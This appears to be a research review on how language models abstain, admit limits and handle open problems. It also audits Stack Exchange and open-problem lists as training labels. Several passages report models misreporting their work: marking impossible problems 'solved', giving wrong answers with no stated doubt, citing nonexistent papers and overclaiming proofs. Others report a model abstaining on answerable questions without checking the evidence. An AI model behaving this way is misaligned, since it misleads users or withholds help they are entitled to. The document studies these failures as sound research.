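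The format probably accounts for much of this. One question concerned Legendre's conjecture, then unsolved, that there is always a prime number between two consecutive squares. A model chose a false statement that sounded like the conjecture over "I don't know", with the comment "This is not an answer, it's an admission of ignorance". It seems to have answered as if one of the other options had to be right. Another item was an instruction to construct a muon collider, to which "I don't know" is an odd response. The test also had no answerable questions, so a program that always chose "I don't know" would have scored 100%.

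### Obscure open problems

Obscure problems are a better test than famous ones. In the closest study to such a test, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, excluding famous ones. Of the 97 it presented as open, five already had published solutions. This error rate is low, but the model chose the problems itself and may have picked ones whose status it could identify correctly.

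The model was much worse at judging its own abilities. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, its estimated chance of success averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The design exaggerates the gap because it included only problems for which the model's estimate was 50% or more, which favours overestimates. The estimates were still somewhat informative. When a problem the model solved was compared with one it failed to solve, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

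This study doesn't show how often a model would invent an answer if a user simply asked about an obscure open problem. A researcher could measure that with pairs of similar questions, one open and one answered. Two collections from October 2026, *OpenFrontiers* (2026) and *OpenProblemBench* (2026), could supply questions, but their own benchmarks score attempted solutions. For now, the main argument for training on obscure questions is the lack of evidence that models already handle them.

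### Too much abstention

Most of the models in AbstentionBench rarely abstained on answerable questions, but this is no longer true of every leading model. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36 to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Some of these abstentions may have been justified, since a model might not have known the answer. But when another wrong answer replaced the correct one, abstention rose by only five percentage points on average. How often a model abstained therefore depended far more on its general readiness to abstain than on whether a correct option was available.

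*EarthRecord* (2026) found a similar difference among agents, which are models that can use tools over many steps. The agents answered questions about changes in satellite images, and 12 of the questions lacked sufficient evidence. In three attempts at each of these 12, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained 35 times out of 36, and GPT-6 Astra abstained every time. On answerable questions that required recognising something, Opus 5.5 and Sol abstained in fewer than 5% of attempts, but Astra abstained in 39%, nearly always without looking at an image. Training on more unanswerable questions could make Astra do this more often. It needs practice in looking for evidence before concluding that there is none.

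### Noticing a limit and reporting it

A model that doesn't admit a limit may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and given an ordinary answer anyway. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tried to distinguish these cases. They wrote 30 mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts the same end 2.84 mm lower. Fourteen models received the problems with no warning about flaws and had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

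Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems, whereas Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Sonnet 5 rejected three. Skill at mechanics explains only part of the difference. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, far more than Opus 4.8, even though it solved fewer of the 25 valid problems in a separate set (16, compared with 19).

Three other recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the flaw and might find the corrected answer useful, but a program that read only the status would miss the flaw. Sonnet 5, by contrast, ran a check that should have exposed the flaw on 14 of the 30 problems but drew the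 wrong conclusion, so it needed better reasoning more than greater willingness to report flaws.

Yang and Wang then retested four models with a different reply form, which offered "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Rejections rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5, from 9 to 30 for Opus 4.8 and from 27 to 30 for Sonnet 5.5. But Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the valid versions instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29. Sonnet 5, which didn't finish all the problems, showed the same trade-off.

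Opus 5's 12 rejections under the original form were unexpectedly few, since it had made 23, 26 and 29 in three runs with the same prompt a day or so earlier. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or its behaviour varies that much. Researchers who tested a model only once before and once after training could mistake a swing of this size for an effect of the data. The study is also small, and eight of the 12 missed rejections involved the beam problem. AI raters, not engineers, decided whether a reply had stated the flaw.

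Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, looked for the same gap in agents that meet conflicting information. They chose questions that a model, working without tools, answered confidently but wrongly, so that evidence it found later would tend to contradict its answer. They used three measures. "Identify" scores whether the agent recognised a conflict or gap while working, compared with matched control questions. "Solve" is the share of those cases in which the agent followed up with a new tool call and finished properly. "Escalate" is the share of wrong final answers in which the agent admitted some uncertainty.

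Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 55% of 116 such questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Its Identify score was 90%, but its Escalate score was zero, meaning that none of its roughly 52 wrong answers mentioned any remaining doubt. But the agent may have concluded that the conflict was settled, so this is weaker evidence of a failure to report than a reply in which a model states a flaw but writes "solved". Some of the other scores rest on very few cases, such as the same agent's Escalate score of 50% on another benchmark, GAIA, which comes from two wrong answers.

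In a simpler test, the researchers supplied two passages that contradicted each other. An agent running GPT-5 acknowledged uncertainty in 3% of its wrong answers, while one running a much smaller model did so in 68%. On MoNaCo, whose questions require information from many documents, a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts raised the GPT-5 agent's Escalate score from 2% to 61%, but its accuracy fell from 30% to 23%.

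Two other studies had similar results. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite answer. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, trained a probe to predict from a model's internal state whether a mathematics problem was solvable, then compared its prediction with what the model wrote. On unsolvable problems in English, the probe's prediction matched what Gemma-4-31B wrote 27% of the time, and 76% when the prompt allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable. The paper treats the probe's output as the model's belief, but the probe was trained on the true labels and may instead detect signs that someone had edited the problem.

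So models often have more information about a limit than their final answers convey, and changing the prompt or reply format can reveal some of it. Researchers who train a model on open problems should therefore compare it with the same model without that training, under such a prompt. If the two do equally well, training on the records has added little beyond what an instruction could achieve.

### What judges and word lists detect

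All these results depend on what counts as an abstention. To check their judge, Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand, using half to refine the judge and half to test it. The judge found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the responses it marked as abstentions were correctly marked. If it missed abstentions at that rate on all kinds of question, a perfect model would have a recall of 0.83. The near-perfect scores on Known Unknowns therefore suggest that it makes most of its mistakes on other kinds. The judge's prompt also included the label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that labels could be wrong. A judge that still relied on the labels in doubtful cases would make models look better than they were.

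The judge's instructions were also lenient. They told it to accept "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as an abstention on a false premise, though that reply identifies no error. For stale questions, they told it to accept an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's knowledge, so a rote caveat would pass. The judge in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) instead labels separately whether a response gives a reason, such as missing information, and whether it attempts an answer. A bare refusal doesn't count as abstention, and the two labels together identify replies that hedge but still answer.

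Clear instructions can make a judge reliable. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a judge with separate guidelines for each scenario, which its developers revised over several rounds. Its labels differed from the majority of three human raters on only 4 of 200 responses, and each time it had counted a response as an abstention when the humans had not. Recognising doubt in an agent's working is harder. The main judge used by Sun and colleagues matched the human majority on 70% of Identify labels and 72% of Escalate labels. The humans agreed with one another on only 76% of Identify labels and 85% of Escalate labels.

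Matching phrases takes fewer resources but is cruder. Yin and colleagues counted a response as uncertain if part of it closely resembled one of a set of reference sentences. These sentences all came from GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, and they acknowledged that other models might express uncertainty differently. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) avoids this problem by checking for an exact "I don't know", which works only for a model trained to use those words.

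Lists of hedging words can also misclassify sentences. The one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "may", "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", with a rule to ignore a word that closely follows a negation. Under this list, "You may divide both sides by two" would count as hedged, but "Nobody has proved this either way" would not. Such counts can reflect a model's style as well. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that markers of performed hesitancy were about twice as dense in text by language models as in text by either of two groups of human writers.

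## Audit of a source: unanswered questions on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange has millions of obscure questions without answers, which could be used as examples for teaching a model to abstain. How useful they are depends on why nobody answered them. Most research on the reasons concerns Stack Overflow, the network's programming site.

### What counts as unanswered

According to Stack Overflow's *The Horror of No Answer* (2010), the network calls a question unanswered if it has no upvoted answer. A question may therefore have several answers and still count as unanswered. Some researchers instead go by whether the asker has accepted an answer. *An Insight into the Unresolved Questions at Stack Overflow* (2018) found that 2.4 million questions, 27% of the site's total in February 2015, were over six months old and had answers but no accepted one. Some of those askers may have used an answer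 and left without accepting it.

The number of unanswered questions depends heavily on how "unanswered" is defined. Saha, Saha and Perry, in *Aren't Those Questions Interesting Enough?*, examined the 3.45 million questions on Stack Overflow in July 2012. About 62% had an accepted answer, 29% had answers but no accepted one, and 9% (300,164) had no answer at all. Counting every question without an accepted answer as unanswered would give 1.3 million, more than three-quarters of which had answers.

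Even a question with no answers may get one later. In July 2012, 8.0% of the questions from 2011 had no answer. Using data from 2018, Mondal, Saifullah and colleagues (2021) reported a figure of 2.8% for 2011 in *Early Detection and Guidelines to Improve Unanswered Questions on Stack Overflow*. Late answers probably explain much of the drop, though the site may also have deleted some old questions.

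### Why questions go unanswered

Saha and colleagues considered three reasons a question might go unanswered: the people who could answer it didn't see it, they saw it but weren't interested, or nobody on the site knew the answer. They concluded that most unanswered questions were of little interest to other users. The median unanswered question had 83 views, compared with 228 for answered ones. Only 89 unanswered questions had a score (upvotes minus downvotes) above 10. The researchers also checked the tags that askers use to label their posts by topic. They found 274 tags under which no question had ever been answered, covering only 378 questions.

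The evidence from tags is weak, because someone who can answer one question about Java can't necessarily answer the next. The view counts are also hard to interpret, because an answer attracts readers who have the same problem, and because the unanswered questions were newer on average and had less time to collect views. The scores are more persuasive. Only 89 of some 300,000 questions reached a score of 10, and even allowing for their age, more would probably have done so if hard and interesting problems made up much of the total.

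Mondal and colleagues compared 4.8 million answered and unanswered questions about four programming languages. The unanswered ones were slightly harder to read and came from less experienced users, but most of the differences were small or negligible. The researchers then read 200 questions of each kind. The unanswered ones often described the problem poorly, included long stretches of code without explanation, or left out details such as the software version. Some raised several issues at once or concerned outdated technology. On a scale from 0 to 5, the researchers rated the suitability of the code at 2.7 for unanswered questions and 3.63 for answered ones. However, they took the unanswered questions from the topics with the most unanswered questions and the answered ones from the topics with the most answered questions, so the topics may account for some of the gap.

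They also trained a program to predict, at the time of posting, whether a question would get an answer. It was right 79% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of answered and unanswered questions. Its inputs included the asker's reputation, the readability of the text and how often questions on the same topic got answers, but no direct measure of difficulty. When the researchers examined 20 unanswered questions that their programs had misclassified, they found reasonably well-written posts about new technologies that few people on the site knew. Such questions are hard for the site's users, but the technologies' developers could probably answer them.

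An earlier study, *Answering questions about unanswered questions of stack overflow* (Asaduzzaman et al., 2013), also sorted unanswered questions by hand. Mondal and colleagues report that it identified 13 factors from 400 questions, including proprietary technology, which few outsiders can use, and irregular or impatient users.

Some "unanswered" questions are answered in the comments, which the site doesn't count as answers. For *How Do I Refactor This?* (2021), two researchers read 259 of the 784 unanswered questions about refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Most had a response in the comments, typically a short suggestion with a link to documentation or an existing answer. Mondal and colleagues also found working solutions in comments.

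A person's failure to answer is also weak evidence of how hard a question is for others. In *Nanomentoring* (2026), people who tried to help with questions from software forums couldn't answer 48% of them, but they thought an expert could quickly answer 91% of the questions they saw. The researchers seem to have selected questions that looked quick to answer, so the 91% doesn't apply to forums in general.

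The studies of Stack Overflow give several common reasons for a missing answer that have nothing to do with the limits of human knowledge. They don't establish what share of unanswered questions is hard, and their findings may not carry over to a site like MathOverflow, where users ask research questions.

### What training corpora keep

Unanswered questions can affect a model only if they are in its training data, and corpora treat them differently. EleutherAI's *stackexchange_dataset* (2020) converts the network's public data files into text for language models, which its documentation describes as question-answer pairs. For its own training corpus, the research group kept at most three answers to each question, each with at least three upvotes. A question without such an answer was probably left out because it can't form a pair, although the description of the method doesn't say so.

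*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), by contrast, describes extracting all questions and answers for a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. Each document combines a question with its comments, its answers and the comments on those answers. The paper mentions no rule for removing unanswered questions, which suggests that the corpus includes them. However, the dataset page, Common Pile's *Stack Exchange*, distinguishes this raw version from a filtered one that the developers used to train their model, Comma v0.1. The model may therefore not have been trained on unanswered questions, even if the raw version includes them.

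Some datasets deliberately keep unanswered questions. *stackexchange-all*, published by raj2708 on Hugging Face, contains data from 362 Stack Exchange communities as of March 2026. It stores answered questions as pairs and unanswered ones as separate text records.

We are inferring how these choices affect a model. If a corpus drops unanswered questions, nearly every question left in it has a good answer, which could strengthen the model's habit of always answering. If a corpus keeps them as bare text, the model mainly gets practice in writing questions. If a developer labelled every question without a formal answer as "unknown", some of those documents would contain the solution in a comment, and the model would learn to answer "unknown" even when the solution is in the preceding text.

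### How UQ selects its questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to find questions on Stack Exchange that are hard and worth answering. They wanted a test for language models that would not become obsolete as soon as models caught up with human experts. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites and reduced them to 500 in three stages.

| Stage | Questions left | Share of previous stage | Share of original |
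|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered questions collected | about 3,000,000 | | 100% |
| Rules on age, views, votes and form | 33,916 | 1.1% | 1.13% |
| Screening by language models | 7,685 | 22.7% | 0.26% |
| Human review | 500 | 6.5% | 0.02% |

To pass the first stage, a question had to be at least two years old, have no answers of any kind, and be in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes. It also needed a minimum number of views (200 to 2,000, depending on the site) and net upvotes (5 to 75). Other rules removed questions with images, "why" in the title, or tags such as "homework" or "advice". The rules on views and votes address lack of interest, the explanation that Saha and colleagues favoured. That is an unlikely reason for a question to go unanswered for two years if thousands of people have read it and many have upvoted it.

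In the second stage, GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and a reasoning model, o4-mini, assessed the question together with that attempt. It judged whether the question was well defined, whether it was approachable (logically sound and solvable in principle), and whether it had an objective, verifiable answer. Nie and colleagues asked for each judgment three times and required a yes every time. o4-mini also estimated the chance that GPT-4o's answer was correct, which had to average no more than 40%, and the chance that experts in the field could solve the problem, which had to average no more than 70%.

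More than three-quarters of the questions failed this screening, although all had passed the rules on age, views and votes. Before the screening, o4-mini's estimates averaged 51% for the chance that GPT-4o had answered correctly and 78% for the chance that experts could solve the problem. These estimates may be too high, since Nie and colleagues found in other tests that models tend to overrate answers. Still, they suggest that an ordinary model from 2024 could answer many popular questions that had gone unanswered for years. The averages fell to 14% and 32% after the screening, but some drop was inevitable because the filter removed questions with high estimates.

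The pass rate also varied widely by subject. Only 152 of 8,994 technology questions (1.7%) passed, compared with 6,167 of 21,344 questions (29%) in science, which includes mathematics. An unanswered programming question is therefore especially poor evidence that nobody knows the answer.

In the final stage, reviewers were meant to judge each question with access to its vote count, its view count and three answers from stronger models. For the larger sites, though, Nie and colleagues mostly took the questions with the most votes, such as the top 200 from MathOverflow and the top 90 from Mathematics. According to their list, they chose at least 414 of the 500 questions by votes alone. They reasoned that the users and moderators of these sites had already weeded out bad questions.

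The 0.02% yield, one question in 6,000, shows how much selection Nie and colleagues thought necessary before calling a question unsolved. It is not an estimate of how many unanswered questions are unsolved, because they wanted a test of manageable size and kept the other 7,000 or so candidates in reserve for later versions. Their rules also removed good questions for unrelated reasons, such as having a diagram, so real open problems must be among the millions they discarded. For a developer who wants to use raw posts as evidence of ignorance, the failure rate in the second stage is more informative, because it comes from questions that had already passed the rules on popularity and age.

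Even the final 500 questions vary in kind. One is to find the largest possible volume of a polyhedron whose edges have a total length of 1. It was posted on the Mathematics site in 2021, has 112 votes, and appears to be an unsolved problem. Another 35 come from the Science Fiction and Fantasy site, where people often describe a half-remembered plot and ask for the book's title. The book's author knows the answer, and many of its readers may too, so such a question isn't an unsolved problem even though it is unanswered on the site.

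Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be unsolved only because they got too little attention, and that a model with good web search might quickly answer some of them. Their pipeline has no fixed step for searching the literature. The dataset stores the comments on each question, but the screening models received only the title, the text and the name of the site, so they could not have detected a solution in a comment.

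### Checking answers without an answer key

These questions have no reference answers to compare a model's answer with, so Nie and colleagues built automatic checkers, which they call validators. The main one uses the reasoning model o3 and has three steps. It first works out what question the answer would fit and compares that with the real question, which catches answers that miss the point. Then it looks for factual and logical errors. Finally, it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It performs each step three times, and an answer has to pass every time to reach the next step.

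To find out how well the validators worked, the researchers needed hard questions with known answers. They took 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, had five models answer 100 each, and hid the correct answers from the validators. The best precision was 40%, meaning that 40% of the answers the validator approved were correct. This came from a version in which o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had to approve an answer. The version with o3 alone, which they used for most of their experiments, had a precision of 31%. The reported percentages make it possible to work out the counts for the best version:

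| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Rejected | 49 | 411 | 460 |
| Total | 65 | 435 | 500 |

This validator was right about 427 of the 500 answers, or 85%. Rejecting every answer would have been right for 435, or 87%. The validator missed three-quarters of the correct answers, but it is still useful for deciding which answers a person should read first, since 40% of the answers it approved were correct, compared with 13% overall.

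Making the validator stricter didn't reliably help. When the researchers increased the repetitions from three to five, the o3 version's precision fell from 31% to 26%, and it found fewer of the correct answers. When simply asked whether an answer was correct, models usually accepted far too many answers, and some favoured answers from their own developer. The three-step design with o3 largely removed this bias.

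Nie and colleagues then ran eight models on the 500 UQ questions. The validator approved at least one answer to 144 of them. Experts and some of the original askers helped check the answers to 91 of these, and found correct answers to 10. Six were in mathematics, and the others were in physics, statistics, programming and the history of computing. The wrong answers often cited papers that don't exist, an error the validator missed because it couldn't search the web.

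The 11% success rate is probably too low, because wrong answers are easier to confirm than right ones and so were overrepresented among the checked answers. If all the remaining 53 questions had correct answers, the rate would be 44%, and if none did, it would be 7%. In UQ Diamond, a subset of the 25 most popular questions, the validator approved four answers. People checked three of them, and all three were wrong.

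The project's website, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, has a leaderboard that ranks models by their number of human-verified answers. In June 2026 it still showed 10 solved questions, and o3 Pro led with four. GPT-5 had the most answers approved by the validator, 88 of 500, but none that a person had confirmed. Experts may not have checked those 88, so some could be correct. The leaderboard covered nine models, none newer than 2025, so it doesn't show how many of the questions could be solved by the models that solved hundreds of open problems in October 2026.

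### Using these questions for training

Nie and colleagues built UQ as a test and report no training on it, so their paper offers no evidence that training on unanswered questions makes a model humbler. It is useful here for what it shows about the labels.

The filters select questions that are popular, clearly worded and hard for GPT-4o, but passing them doesn't prove that a question is unsolved. Models in 2025 could answer at least 10 of the 500 questions. The true number was probably higher, because people checked only some of the answers and the validator rejects many correct ones. The labels in a downloaded copy can also go out of date as questions are solved. Nie and colleagues suggest releasing a new version once experts have confirmed that at least 20% of the questions are solved. Nearly 100 labels in a downloaded copy could be wrong by then, although the website marks solved questions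 one by one.

A more accurate label would record only what a developer knows, for example "no answer on MathOverflow by August 2025". Developers would then reserve the claim that nobody has an answer for questions on expert-kept lists of unsolved problems.

The developer would still have to test each question on the model being trained, because UQ's difficulty filter depends on GPT-4o's attempts and a stronger model might solve many questions that passed it. An automatic validator is a poor way to score such a test. In the test on Humanity's Last Exam, 49 of the 460 answers that the best validator rejected were correct. Training the models to abstain on every rejected answer would therefore have taught over-refusal in about 11% of those examples. Of all the answers, rejected or not, 13% were correct, so a rejection added little evidence that a model should have abstained. This is also a problem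 for reinforcement learning.

In mathematics, a developer can get a more reliable check from a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Nie and colleagues mention this option but chose methods that work across all their subjects. A proof assistant can confirm that a model has solved a problem, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the problem is open.

Nie and colleagues collected 30 questions with known answers to help design UQ's validators, using the same selection criteria as for the unanswered questions. A training set could include a larger collection of this kind, which would give a developer answerable questions that resemble the unanswered ones in style, subject and popularity. The developer would need such questions to test whether a model hedges just because a question looks like an unanswered one.

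## Audit of a source: lists of unsolved problems

Lists of unsolved problems look more promising as training data than unanswered posts because, unlike the posts, they record somebody's judgment that nobody knows the answer. But the people who compile the lists can overlook an existing solution, and a correct "unsolved" label becomes wrong when someone solves the problem.

### Who vouches for "open"

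The list that researchers have checked most thoroughly is probably Erdős Problems, a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. When Erdős had stated a problem ambiguously, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. He hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core that could "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge", which is what a developer would want from such data. In August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

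On this site, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, according to Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*.

Other lists depend on other people's judgment. *OpenFrontiers*, which combined 12,151 records from 62 collections in October 2026, shows how much they vary.

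| Collection | Who decides that a problem is open | Records in the combined collection |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problems | Bloom, with corrections from users | 634, nearly all "open" |
| Kourovka Notebook (group theory) | Its editors, in each new edition | An index only |
| American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) lists | Workshop participants, with no claim about the present | 3,470, nearly all "unassessed" |
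| Wikipedia's subject lists | Volunteer editors | 13 lists, with at most 20 records each |

The statuses in this collection come directly from the sources and were not checked. Of the records, 50.7% are labelled "open" and another 46.0% are "unassessed", mostly because the source made no claim about whether the problem was still open. Training a model to call all 12,151 problems unsolved would therefore go far beyond what the sources claim. The collection is also 93% mathematics, so it offers little material on the limits of knowledge in medicine or history.

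In fields without such lists, a language model can extract open questions from papers. For *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) extracted 5,058 problems from the titles and abstracts of database papers and 6,885 from those of AI papers. Only 25% of the database problems and 19% of the AI problems matched one in their hand-compiled catalogues, usually as a narrower version. They couldn't tell whether the catalogues were too limited or the extracted problems too specific. Extraction alone also doesn't show whether a problem is still open after its paper has appeared. *OpenProblemBench* used extraction only to find candidates. Its developers then reviewed the source papers and later literature, and kept 82 problems for which they found no complete solution.

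### Labels that were wrong from the start

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney told Scientific American that several open problems on Bloom's site looked too approachable. One was problem 339, which concerns the whole numbers that are sums of a fixed number of different members of a given set. When Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, it found a published solution on the first attempt. He and Mark Sellke then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem marked open, telling it to look despite the label. Bubeck and colleagues report that it found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others. At the end of October 2025, the site still listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

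People had missed these solutions for ordinary reasons. The paper that settles problem 515 proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief side remark in a 1961 paper and relies on an earlier paper in German.

A wrong label can also mislead people who use AI to solve problems. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333 that he and a friend had obtained from a language model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved before any human. Within hours, Quanta Magazine reports, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper.

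Google DeepMind had already run a larger check. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave all 700 problems then marked open to an agent built on Google's Gemini model (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent tried to solve each problem and checked its own answer. Mathematicians then reviewed the 212 answers that passed. The table accounts for all 700 problems.

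| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| The agent's own check passed no answer | 488 |
| Answer wrong | 137 |
| Answer correct, but to an unintended version of the problem | 50 |
| Reviewers couldn't classify the answer, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |
| Answer correct, with a solution already in the literature | 8 |
| Answer correct and apparently new | 5 |

The eight existing solutions put the error rate among the 700 problems at about 1% or more. The agent's task was to solve problems, and nobody systematically searched the literature on the 488 for which it had no acceptable answer. Six of the eight problems have numbers below 1,000, and Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 problems by August 2025, so those six were probably on the site when GPT-5 searched for solutions to every open problem and missed them. Together, the two efforts found 18 wrong labels on a list of about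 700 open problems, or roughly 2.6%, and the true share is higher if any existing solutions remain undiscovered. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had found even the five apparently new solutions before but hadn't considered them worth publishing.

Dividing 13 by 700 also doesn't give the agent's success rate. For five of the 13 problems, the agent found a solution in an existing paper, and for three more it worked out a solution that humans had already published. Another three were partial solutions, which answered one question in a problem with several. Only two were complete new solutions, and one of those follows immediately from earlier results. The 700 also include questions that were already solved or were misstated, and the agent may have rejected some of its own correct answers.

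Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. One had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose writers seem not to have realised that they had solved an Erdős problem. Another was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's mathematics olympiad team. A model trained to answer "nobody knows" to such a question would learn to over-refuse.

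In some of the 50 correct answers to unintended versions, the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often, the agent had misread a technical term because the researchers hadn't given it the site's definitions. A proof assistant can't detect either mistake. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that checking a formal proof doesn't establish that it captures the intended problem or that the result is new. For example, another DeepMind team announced in May 2026 that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, with formal proofs. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that the nine formal statements belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

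A model may even give a published proof without identifying it as published. Bubeck and colleagues describe two researchers who asked GPT-5 about a question in coding theory. After several faulty arguments, it produced a proof of a lower bound. The researchers later learned that Noga Alon had published the result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper. If a developer had labelled this question "open", training on that label would have taught the model to withhold an answer it could already give.

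### Labels that expire

Even accurate labels went out of date quickly in 2026. For a benchmark, *OpenFrontiers* collected 110 problems that were still open at the start of the year and for which a solution had since been found. Forty came from Erdős Problems and 16 from the Kourovka Notebook. The paper confirmed 85 of the solutions with a formal proof or by recomputing an explicit object such as a counterexample. Four were still awaiting verification.

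| When the solution appeared | AI credited with the key mathematics | AI assisted humans | No AI use disclosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2026 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 34 |
| July to September 2026 | 41 | 22 | 13 | 76 |
| Total | 55 | 36 | 19 | 110 |

The developers selected these problems, so 110 is not the total number solved in 2026. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) give a broader count in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*. They had a language model read 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August and identify those that disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution by AI. These papers dealt with named open problems in 717 instances and described the problem as fully resolved in 510 of them. The figure relies on the papers' own claims, which nobody checked independently, and researchers are more likely to write a paper when they succeed.

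Some of the solved problems were famous. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for large n the number is below n raised to any fixed power greater than 1, such as n^1.01. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine, but on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. A model with older training data might therefore wrongly say that the conjecture is still open and probably true.

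The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is a nonzero constant. On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. On 1 August, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced ten more advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three Erdős problems. People who maintain lists of open problems also struggle to keep up. *OpenFrontiers* had to move four problems from its open set to its solved set after its developers reviewed an early version of the benchmark. One was whether the infinite sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + ... is irrational.

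### "Open" does not mean beyond the model

A model in training may be able to solve a problem that no human has solved. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested this on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 open problems on his site. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a formal proof or disproof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five.

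One of the five was a 1931 question that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) form such a set, with N = 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, some sets have N below that fraction of 2^n.

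Other people and systems were working on these problems too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A quarter of the labels were out of date within about three months. This is probably faster than on a typical list, since Bloom had picked problems that attract attention. No model that Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so without a search those models had no access to any of the 17 solutions.

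The 82 problems in *OpenProblemBench* are from mathematics and theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra had an average solve rate of 14.0%, and six other models had rates between 2.4% and 7.0%. Four language models graded the solutions without reference answers. Two marked nine problems as solved by Astra, while the others marked 13 and 15. The 14% may be too high, since UQ's validators, which also lacked reference answers, approved more wrong answers than right ones. The graders also recorded overclaiming, such as presenting a check of finitely many cases as proof of a statement about infinitely many. Models that attempt open problems therefore need to learn to describe accurately how far they got.

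At these rates, a model that attempts a hard open problem will usually fail, but a developer cannot assume that every confident answer is false. This matters especially in reinforcement learning, where rewarding a model for abstaining would penalise a correct solution.

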